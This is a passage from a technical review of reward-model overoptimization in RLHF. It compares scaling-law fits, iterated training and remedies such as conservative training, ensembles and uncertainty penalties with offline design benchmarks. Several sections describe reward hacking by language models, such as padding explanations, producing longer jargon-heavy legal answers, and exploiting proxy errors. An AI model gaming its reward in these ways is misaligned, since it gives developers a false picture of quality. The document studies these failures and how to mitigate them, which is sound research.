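4. They optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The proxy learns only which answer was preferred, as it would from human raters. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the proxies are smaller than the gold model because even a large reward model generally cannot reproduce human judgement exactly. A small model imitating a large one therefore resembles a large model imitating people.

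One pool of answers is enough to plot the whole best-of-n curve. If the pool holds N answers, the one ranked i-th from the bottom by the proxy is selected from a random draw of n answers with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In a pool of four, for example, the top answer is selected in half of all draws of two. The average of the gold scores, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected gold score for each n up to N.

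### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average score to zero, scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, and plotted them against d = √KL. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gains and β governs how quickly they erode. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. They link regressional Goodhart, the effect of noise in the proxy, to how far α falls below the slope of the proxy score.

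The best-of-n gain peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The gain falls to zero at d = α/β. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, and falls to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats. Because KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, the peak requires choosing the best of about 150 answers, and losing the whole gain requires about 24 million. Few developers would sample that many, but at n = 60,000 the gain would already have fallen from its peak of 1 to 0.66.

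For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats, and the gain returns to zero at about 55 nats. Whatever the coefficients, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence for reinforcement learning, compared with four times for best-of-n. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say it probably does not hold there.

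The best-of-n formula passed an unusually strong test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new gold scores well. They also extrapolated the reinforcement-learning formula from low to high KL divergence, but they had already seen the high-KL data when they chose that formula. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

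### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant while β fell. Small changes in β move the reinforcement-learning peak a long way because the peak's position depends exponentially on β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.

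More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies barely beat chance, which corresponds to a validation loss of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and training on the same comparisons four times gave 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

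They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues tested their √log M rule, where M is the number of comparisons, and it fitted the peak gold scores well. But for their smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for √log M. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the peak score grows slowly with M than that it follows the square-root rule.

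The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Two policy sizes are weak evidence, but if the result holds generally, overoptimization depends mainly on the proxy. That would help the case for design testbeds, whose optimizers are very different from language models.

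The most surprising result was that runs with different KL penalties all followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. A stronger penalty made a run settle earlier on that curve, as stopping it early would have. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

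A KL penalty therefore has to beat an unmodified search that stops earlier, just as a penalty in a design problem does.

### Several rounds of training

Developers often collect new comparisons on the optimized policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that distances add up, and that the coefficients stay the same. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

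R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With k rounds, the gain is βd log k larger than with a single round over the same distance. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so returns diminish quickly.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 million or 160 million parameters. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence in every variant that restarted from the original policy. Improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

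Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it used more data. Variants that kept the amount of data constant also improved greatly on the first round, so new comparisons also help by covering the answers the current policy gives. The first round may also have been unusually weak, since Gao and colleagues' proxies learned almost nothing from so few comparisons.

These results agree with the prediction of diminishing returns but do not test the log k formula. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy and covers a short distance. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, policies carried over from one round to the next had already overoptimized in the first round and could not recover. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, but then distances do not accumulate across rounds.

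### Tests with other kinds of truth

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* examines direct preference optimization and two related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts on summaries as the truth. Performance again rose and then fell. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The evidence for the rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the reinforcement-learning formula. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment, small policies overoptimized much sooner than large ones, perhaps because these methods have no separate reward model, so a smaller policy also means a smaller proxy.

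Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used real human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They did not generate new text. Instead, they gave more weight to items with high proxy scores, as an ideal KL-penalized training run would. They proved that, for small KL divergence, average human-rated quality changes by approximately

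A√KL + B·KL

In terms of d, this is d(A + Bd), the best-of-n formula with B in place of −β. The proof requires only mild conditions, so almost any proxy, and likewise a surrogate in a design problem, would follow this form if optimization is gentle enough. A good fit at low KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that two settings share a cause of failure. Choi and colleagues checked their predictions only up to 0.10 nats, and even choosing the better of two answers already gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. Their results do not show whether human-rated quality peaks where a gold model's score does.

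They also trained a small model with direct preference optimization. Judged by a second reward model, it achieved about half the gain of ideal reweighting at the same KL divergence. This result is relevant to the work of Aouad and colleagues, who used best-of-n and ideal reweighting but did not train a policy. They name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

Two experiments from late 2026 replace the gold model with answers that a program can check. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain decisions by an access policy, a set of rules that allows or blocks an action. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features caused each decision and score the explanation. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained the model on flawed versions of this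 score.

One flawed version of the score checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three would do. The proxy score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the exact score was the reward, the true score rose to 0.871 on average. A reward for the correct decision alone reached its maximum almost at once, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Proxies that mostly preserved the ranking of explanations did no harm, and one of these was a language model used as a judge.

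Arunkumar and colleagues could predict which kind of failure each flawed score would cause from how often it ranked the worse of two explanations higher, the direction of its errors, and a short trial run. The size of the damage did not replicate across models and training setups. The experiment shows real overoptimization, measured against an exact truth, but most of the proxies were hand-written programs with deliberate flaws, so it is weak evidence about the errors a reward model acquires from scarce data.

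*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar decline in legal reasoning. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers also became longer and denser with citations and legal jargon.

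Neither experiment fits Gao and colleagues' curves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true score can peak and then fall, rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

### Errors that the gold model shares with its proxies

A gold model's scores don't always match what people want. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The traditional answer, a sponge, gets a gold score of 0.48. A long-winded answer about a pothole, which the proxy chose from 30,000 candidates, gets 0.55.

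A proxy trained on the gold model's labels also learns the gold model's mistakes. Suppose that human judgement, the gold model's error and the proxy's additional error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The gold score is the sum of the first two, and the proxy score is the sum of all three. Among answers with a proxy score of 3, the expected gold score is 2 and the expected human score is 1. Measuring with the gold model would therefore suggest that two thirds of the apparent gain was real, when only one third was real by human judgement.

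The result may not carry over to a reward model that learns from people. The gold model and the proxies all have the GPT-3 architecture and presumably learned from similar text, so a proxy may be easier to train to imitate the gold model than to imitate a person. If so, the proxy's errors would be too small, and the measured peak would be too high and come too late. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as a reason why their results might not transfer.

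A gold model from another company might not solve the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025, not the team that reviewed offline design). The study found that models' errors depend substantially on one another, and that different architectures or providers do not guarantee independent errors.

Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, encountered the same problem in DNA design. They trained a generator to produce sequences that increase gene activity in a human liver cell line, optimizing it against one learned predictor and evaluating it with another. The two predictors had the same architecture but were trained on data from different chromosomes.

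| Measure | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Activity according to the second predictor | 5.61 | 6.44 |
| Sequences passing an independent test | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Correlation with the short patterns in highly active natural DNA | 0.887 | 0.307 |

The second predictor ranked the version without a penalty higher. The independent test, a classifier trained on a different laboratory measurement of the same cells, gave the opposite ranking, and the penalized version's sequences also looked far more natural. Wang and colleagues conclude that the unpenalized generator had overoptimized and that the second predictor missed this, despite its separate training data, because different chromosomes contain many similar stretches of DNA.

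### Cost, realism and exactness

| | Design problem with a formula | Gold reward model | Exact check of a language model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a true score | Almost nothing | One run of a large model | Almost nothing |
| Cost of optimization | Small | Sampling or training a language model | Sampling or training a language model |
| What the truth represents | An artificial goal | Human judgement, with errors | Correctness on a narrow task |
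| Proxy's errors | The researcher can control them | They arise from training and are hard to control | Mostly hand-written so far |
| Best possible score | Often known | Unknown | Known |

Best-of-n requires the least scoring by the gold model. Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, about a million in all. Because best-of-n only selects from this pool, they could reuse the same gold scores for every proxy. Reinforcement learning produces new answers in every run, which the gold model must then score. Wolf and colleagues ran most of their settings with eight random seeds but had the resources for only four in one setting.

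Design problems save less computing, compared with language-model experiments, than they did in 2022. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their experiment on a laptop and on a single modest graphics processor. Researchers can now test language models against exact ground truth with little computing power, at least for small models and narrow tasks. Design problems still allow far more repetitions and finer control of the proxy's errors. In a language-model experiment, a researcher who sees the gold score fall has to guess which error caused it.

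### Whether the curves fit design data

Nobody appears to have fitted Gao and colleagues' curves to data from offline design. Best-of-n would be the easiest method to start with. A generator trained on the dataset would propose designs, the surrogate would pick the best of n, and the formula or table would supply the true scores. The expression for KL divergence would be the same as in Gao and colleagues' work. Gradient ascent on a single design has no comparable KL divergence, so its curve would need another measure of optimization pressure, such as the number of steps.

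The two earlier best-of-n examples, one with independent normal noise in the proxy and one with rare large errors, suggest that the fit would depend on the surrogate's errors. The last column shows the best-of-n formula with the α and β that best fit the rare-error case.

| n | KL (nats) | True quality, independent noise | True quality, rare large errors | Formula fitted to rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
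| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With independent noise, true quality stays between 0.92 and 0.95 times √KL, so the formula fits well with β close to zero. With rare large errors, the formula fits badly, putting the peak at about n = 22 when the real peak is at about n = 130. Beyond the real peak, true quality falls to zero and stays there, but the formula's predicted value keeps falling without limit.

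A trained surrogate could behave like either example or neither. If its curve had the same shape as Gao and colleagues' well beyond the first nat or so, and its β fell as the surrogate grew, that would be evidence that design surrogates and reward models fail for similar reasons. The formula and lookup-table benchmarks already provide everything needed for the experiment.

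## Do remedies behave the same way in both settings?

Design problems could help a developer choose a mitigation if the remedies that work on them also worked with reward models, in roughly the same order of effectiveness. The overoptimization curves of the two settings wouldn't need to match. No study appears to have tested the same remedies in both settings under the same rules, so the comparison has to rely on separate experiments that differ in many other ways.

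### Conservative training

Conservative objective models (COMs), which Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021, change the training of the surrogate and leave the search alone. During training, the program starts from recorded designs, climbs the current surrogate by gradient ascent and collects the points it reaches. It then lowers the predictions at those points and raises them on the data. The loss is

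½ · mean over D of (f̂(x) − y)² + α · (mean over μ of f̂(x) − mean over D of f̂(x))

where μ is the set of points reached by ascent and α is the weight of the penalty. Without the last term, the penalty would drag down predictions everywhere, including on the data. The final search takes 50 steps, the same number that produced the penalized points, so it stays in the region where training has made the surrogate cautious.

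Trabucco and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the network, that if α is large enough, the average prediction at the points reached is no higher than the average true score there. This doesn't guarantee good designs, because predictions too low to be useful also satisfy the bound.

The robot with overlong legs shows the trade-off. Suppose the ascent takes 16 steps both in training and in the final search, with a step size that moves the unpenalized search by 0.5 per step. Minimizing the loss then reduces the fitted line's slope from 0.8 to 0.8/(1 + 30α), which shortens each step.

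| α | Slope | Final leg length | True speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The search starts from a speed of 1.6, so a moderate penalty prevents overoptimization, while a heavy one blocks most of the possible gain. But the unpenalized search also reaches 2.5 if it stops after six steps. In one dimension, the penalty can only slow the search, but in many dimensions it can also change the search's direction, which it must do to outperform early stopping. Gao and colleagues' KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, so it seems to have been no better than early stopping.

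Trabucco and colleagues later compared COMs with plain gradient ascent and with ascent on an ensemble of five surrogates. The scores are again for the best of 128 designs.

| Task | Best in dataset | Plain ascent | Mean of five | Minimum of five | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 | 0.479 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.949 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.586 | 1.391 | 2.056 |
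| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0.730 |
| ChEMBL | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.652 | 0.653 | 0.633 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.506 | 0.439 |
| NAS | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.459 |

Conservatism helps most on the robot tasks. On Ant, the search does worse than its starting points without the conservative penalty and clearly better than them with it. The doubling on Hopper is weak evidence, since that task's oracle scores don't match its own data. On TF Bind 8, which has no invalid designs to avoid, the penalty makes no measurable difference. The lead on TF Bind 10 is about 1.5 standard errors, and no method in Qian and colleagues' 2026 comparison scored that high.

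Superconductor is the task where conservatism clearly hurts performance. COMs scores 0.439 against 0.518 for plain ascent, a gap of more than five standard errors, although errors shared with the learned oracle may inflate plain ascent's score. The Ant result may instead be biased in favour of COMs, because the robot's fixed controller works better with familiar bodies.

The table's comparison with plain ascent also mixes the effect of conservative training with that of a shorter search, because plain ascent took 200 steps and COMs took 50 in the original experiments. Trabucco and colleagues partly address this by plotting the true score at every step. COMs reached good designs and stayed there as the search continued, whereas plain ascent did not. This stability is useful even where it doesn't raise the peak score, because nobody could have known when to stop plain ascent without seeing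 the true scores.

### A conservative reward model

No one seems to have published a test of the COMs loss on a reward model. The closest work is *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024). It starts from an objective that trains the reward model against an adversary, a policy optimized for high reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. This adversary has the same role as gradient ascent in COMs.

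Following the COMs recipe all the way leads to a surprisingly familiar method. Let b be the weight of the KL penalty and π* the adversary's best policy against the reward r. A standard result is that

r(a) = b · log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + b · log Z

where Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The adversary's average reward minus its KL cost is exactly b · log Z. COMs would subtract the average reward on the data, which here means the answers that raters preferred. The difference is

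−b · mean of log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) over preferred answers

To make this small, training has to make the preferred answers more probable under π*, as ordinary training on good examples does. Yang and colleagues derive a similar term under further assumptions, then relax the link between the reward and π*. Their reward model keeps the language model's original output layer beside the new reward layer, and it is still trained to generate the preferred answers while it learns to score.

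Yang and colleagues trained proxies on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 7 billion parameters, then used best-of-n up to n = 405. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, the gold score reached about 1.5 with regularization, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary reward model. In reinforcement learning, gold scores began to fall early in training with the ordinary proxies but kept rising with the regularized ones. Regularization also worked when a quarter of the preference labels were flipped.

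This broadly agrees with the robot results. But the gold model and the larger proxies both come from Mistral 7B, so a method that preserves a proxy's pretrained features may also keep its errors close to the gold model's. The advantage was smaller for proxies built on a different model, Gemma 2B, although their smaller size may also explain this. The experiment also tests practice at writing, and the adversarial argument is only a motivation for that practice. A design surrogate trained from scratch has no writing ability to preserve, so this version of the remedy can't be tried on most design benchmarks.

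### Ensembles

An ensemble is the one remedy that researchers have tried in nearly the same form on both sides. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and five proxies in place of one. The five learned from identical data. They differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Coste and colleagues combined their scores in three ways:

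- the mean of the five rewards
- the minimum of the five rewards
- the mean minus λ times the variance among the five

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the proxies had 44 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy with clean labels, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case, but those that used the mean score did overoptimize with noisy labels.

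Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance reduced the decline in gold score but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a small weight of 0.01 did. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. The ensemble therefore helped prevent the decline without that loss, which a stronger KL penalty alone did not do.

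The Design-Bench scores show a similar pattern. On Ant, taking the minimum of five surrogates raises the score from 0.293 to 0.479, far more than chance would explain, but still below the search's starting score of 0.565. On ChEMBL, it raises the score from 0.307 to 0.653 and cuts the standard deviation across runs from 0.308 to 0.024. On TF Bind 8, the change from 0.977 to 0.984 is within the noise. In both settings, five models trained on the same data reduce the damage from a strong search but don't reliably prevent it. The Design-Bench comparison holds the number of steps fixed at 200, unlike the COMs comparison.

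Coste and colleagues found the mean clearly weaker than the minimum under noisy labels, but in Design-Bench the two are hard to tell apart on any task. The earlier best-of-10,000 examples suggest why the order might change, and the table extends them to five proxies.

| Error in each proxy | One proxy | Mean of five | Minimum of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, independent between proxies | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
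| Rare huge overestimates, independent between proxies | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Rare huge overestimates, the same in all five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries are the expected true quality of the selected candidate. Averaging cancels ordinary noise better than taking the minimum, but it does not protect against rare huge errors, because one large overestimate is enough to raise the mean. The minimum is unaffected by such an error as long as at least one proxy does not have it. Neither rule helps if all five proxies have the same error. A design benchmark could therefore predict the better rule for reward models only if its surrogates had the same mixture of errors as the reward models.

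Ensembles of reward models are limited mainly by the mistakes their members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimizing against one reward model often fails to improve the score from another trained on the same data. Ensembles helped, and they helped more when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some kinds of reward hacking persisted even with separate pretraining, because every member had similar errors.

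This is less optimistic than Coste and colleagues' conclusion that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n. Both findings can be true if the proxies and the gold model share some errors, because the gold score can't reveal those. Design surrogates usually start from random weights, so their ensembles resemble ensembles of separately pretrained models, which are more effective but, for language models, take far more compute. Success with five small surrogates may therefore overstate how well five fine-tuned copies of one reward model would work.

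Later work has mostly tried to make ensembles more varied or reduce the compute they need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share one large network and add several small output layers, and others that add small trainable modules throughout the network. One comparison found the second kind more effective against reward hacking. Design researchers have little reason to try these shortcuts, since training five full surrogates takes them very little compute.

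### Penalties on unfamiliar answers

A program can also leave the proxy as it is and lower the score of any candidate that looks unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this for best-of-n in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small second network on the language model's ordinary answers to predict the values in one internal layer of the reward model. The prediction is accurate for similar answers but tends to be wrong for strange ones, so they subtract the size of the error, times a weight, from the reward.

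The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and counted only correct answers as good, so true quality could be measured exactly. The second network learned only from grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Selection by | Best over all n | At n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Reward with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
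| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | Reward | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| MATH-500 | Reward with penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| MATH-500 | Penalty alone | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward with penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty adds 9.6 points at n = 512. Choosing the best n for the ordinary reward model would recover 7.8 of them, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding the harm of too large an n. The other 1.8 points are a gain over the ordinary reward model at its best n. On the two harder tests, the penalized reward at n = 512 does worse than the ordinary reward with a well-chosen n, though someone who doesn't know the right n would still prefer the penalty.

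Using the penalty alone, which means ignoring the reward and picking the answer that looks most typical, works best on both harder tests. Yu and colleagues explain that superficial signs of quality mislead the reward model on problems much harder than those it was trained on. In their example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, while the penalized reward ranked it 996th. That answer also did not follow the requested format, and the penalty may have detected this, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from recognizing sound reasoning.

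This ranking should not carry over to offline design. A competent language model's typical answer is often correct, but a typical design in a benchmark dataset is mediocre because the benchmark has removed the best ones. A rule that always picked the most familiar design could therefore hardly beat the data. Combining the penalty with a surrogate is more promising and would be easy to test, since a surrogate also has internal layers and the second network could learn from the recorded designs.

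In the language-model experiments, a larger second network predicted the reward model's internal values more accurately but was worse at catching bad answers. Accuracy at n = 512 was 80.2% with one of the full-sized networks and 82.2% with its lightweight counterpart. Yu and colleagues think the larger network had learned to predict well even for unfamiliar answers, so its prediction error no longer distinguished them. It would be worth checking whether small surrogates in offline design problems give the same result, which would suggest a general property of this kind of penalty.

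### A report that caution backfires

*Pessimism's Paradox* reports that a more conservative first stage of training led to more reward hacking in the second. If this result held up, it would be the most serious conflict between the two settings. The experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter policy at three strengths of conservatism (β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38). It used the average of three small reward models as the proxy and accuracy on GSM8K as the measure of true performance. The reported damage from reward hacking rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

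With only three settings, a rank correlation of 1.0 would occur by chance one time in six, so it can't support the paper's claim of p < 0.05. The design also changes two things at once, because the weight of the KL penalty in the online stage is proportional to β as well. The most conservative first stage was therefore followed by the most heavily penalized second stage.

A deeper problem is how the paper interprets its measure of damage. The measure divides the proxy score and the true score by their starting values, subtracts the true ratio from the proxy ratio, and adds up the difference whenever it is positive. For most of the training the difference was negative, meaning that the true score had grown more than the proxy by this measure. The paper interprets the negative values as the proxy overestimating true performance, but they indicate the opposite.

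For the least conservative model, the difference swung to about −3 million. The formula uses a constant of about 0.0000001 to avoid division by zero, so a number this large suggests that the model's first accuracy measurement was zero. A later accuracy of 36% would then count as growth of 3 million. If so, the measure could detect damage to that model only when the model got every question wrong, and its low total doesn't show whether it hacked the reward.

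The proposed mechanism is also poorly supported. The measured distances contradict the idea that conservative models write answers further from the reward models' training data, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere. The paper says that a higher β makes answers less varied, but the proof in its appendix shows the opposite, and the measured variety was almost the same for all three models.

Conservative training might still make later optimization riskier, for example by leaving the policy with too few kinds of answer to learn from. A design problem would be a good place to test this. A researcher could train generators of Ehrlich sequences with ten levels of conservatism, optimize each one against a separately trained surrogate under the same penalty, and repeat this on hundreds of functions. The true score would not need to be divided by a starting value.

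### Methods applied to more than one kind of problem

Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, appears at first to have been through both settings, since their paper reports experiments on medical questions and on Ehrlich functions. The method needs a safe policy π₀ and an optimized policy π. It deploys a mixture that gives each output a probability proportional to

min(π(a), c · π₀(a))

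so that no output gains too much over its safe probability. Suppose the safe policy produces three sequences with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the optimized policy produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With c = 2 the capped values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If the third sequence is infeasible, the cap has lowered the rate of failures from 70% to 40%.

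The method chooses c using labelled outputs from earlier policies. It reweights these outputs to estimate how often each capped policy would fail. It starts from the safest value of c and raises it until the estimated failure rate plus a margin exceeds the user's limit.

On Ehrlich functions with 32 letters, more than 80% of the sequences produced by a small language model without the cap were soon infeasible. The cap kept the infeasible share near the chosen limit. Limits above 60% gave slightly better final scores than no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations.

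In the medical experiment, a program filtered answers that a language model had already written, removing claims whose confidence score fell below a threshold. The method set the threshold to keep the share of false claims among the remaining ones below a target. The experiment didn't optimize a policy or apply a cap, so it provides no evidence about whether the cap works against a reward model.

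Such a test would be worth running because a cap on the probability ratio blocks the policies that defeat a KL penalty when errors are heavy-tailed. Those policies make an extremely rare answer many thousands of times more probable. The Ehrlich experiment used true feedback in every round, but the first round needs only labelled outputs from the safe policy and would work offline. However, the guarantee applies to the failure rate and doesn't cover the average score unless the user defines a low score as a failure.

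Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, come closer to a matched comparison. They start from a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a design in many small steps, and optimize it against a learned reward with two penalties. One is the KL divergence from the original generator, which keeps designs valid. The other is an estimate ĝ of the reward model's uncertainty, which is high where labelled data are scarce. The ideal result gives each design x a probability proportional to

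p₀(x) · exp((r̂(x) − ĝ(x)) / α)

where p₀ is the original generator, r̂ the learned reward and α the weight of the KL penalty.

The KL penalty and the uncertainty penalty have different effects. Suppose the generator produces ordinary designs 90% of the time, with a predicted reward of 0.5, and valid but unfamiliar designs 9% of the time, with a predicted reward of 0.9. With α = 0.1 and no uncertainty penalty, unfamiliar designs make up about 85% of the output from these two groups. Subtracting an uncertainty of 0.05 from the reward for ordinary designs and 0.6 from the reward for unfamiliar ones reduces that share to about 2%. The KL penalty alone doesn't prevent the shift because the original generator already produces unfamiliar designs fairly often.

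Uehara and colleagues applied the method to DNA enhancers of 200 letters, RNA sequences of 50 letters, and images. One of its two versions accounts for uncertainty by training an ensemble of models on resampled data and using their lowest prediction as the reward. In all three applications, both versions beat the same optimization without the uncertainty penalty at the same KL weight.

The image task resembles training from feedback. The reward model learned from people's ratings of photographs, and a separate model of aesthetic taste supplied the true score. The aesthetic model gave high scores to nearly identical images regardless of the prompt, so Uehara and colleagues set the true score to zero for any image that did not contain the requested object. With this correction, the remedy helped in both settings, which is some of the best available evidence that an effect carries over. But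 a learned model supplied the true score in all three tasks, and none of them involved a language model.

### Experiments that would close the gaps

The evidence suggests that, in general, caution about regions with little data usually helps in both settings when the search is strong, but can worsen results when the proxy is already reliable. Showing that the same remedy is best in both would require experiments that use the same search method, such as best-of-n, and the same measure of optimization pressure.

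| Remedy | Main obstacle to comparing results now | Experiment to run |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative training | Yang and colleagues changed the method for language models | The COMs loss on a reward model, with high-reward answers as the penalized points |
| Ensembles | Different searches, and members that share pretraining only in language models | Mean and minimum under best-of-n in both settings, with and without shared pretraining |
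| Penalty on unfamiliar candidates | No design result | The penalty of Yu and colleagues on a surrogate's internal layer |
| Cap on the probability ratio | No optimized policy in the medical test | The cap on a policy trained against a reward model |
| Uncertainty and KL penalties together | Learned truth in every task | The method of Uehara and colleagues on Ehrlich functions and on a language model with checkable answers |

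### How tuning against the true score spoils a test

Every remedy here has at least one setting, and the choice of its value can decide the result. In the robot example, an experimenter who tries the four values of α and keeps the one with the highest true speed will report an improvement from 0 to 2.5. Choosing the number of steps for the plain search in the same way also gives 2.5. The penalty looks valuable only because the experimenter used true speed to tune α but not the number of steps.

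Chance adds to the problem. If a remedy does nothing and its measured score has a standard error of 0.02, the best of ten settings will appear to gain 0.03 on average. That is more than the leading method's 0.028 advantage over plain ascent on TF Bind 10 in Qian and colleagues' comparison.

Design-Bench's rules forbid any use of the oracle for tuning. Trabucco and colleagues tried to respect this in COMs by replacing α with a limit τ on how far predictions at the penalized points may exceed those on the data. They used τ = 0.5 for all continuous tasks and 2.0 for all discrete ones. A smaller τ should mean more caution, but results were more stable with a larger τ in their test of different values. This is hard to reconcile with the formula and makes τ difficult to choose for a new problem.

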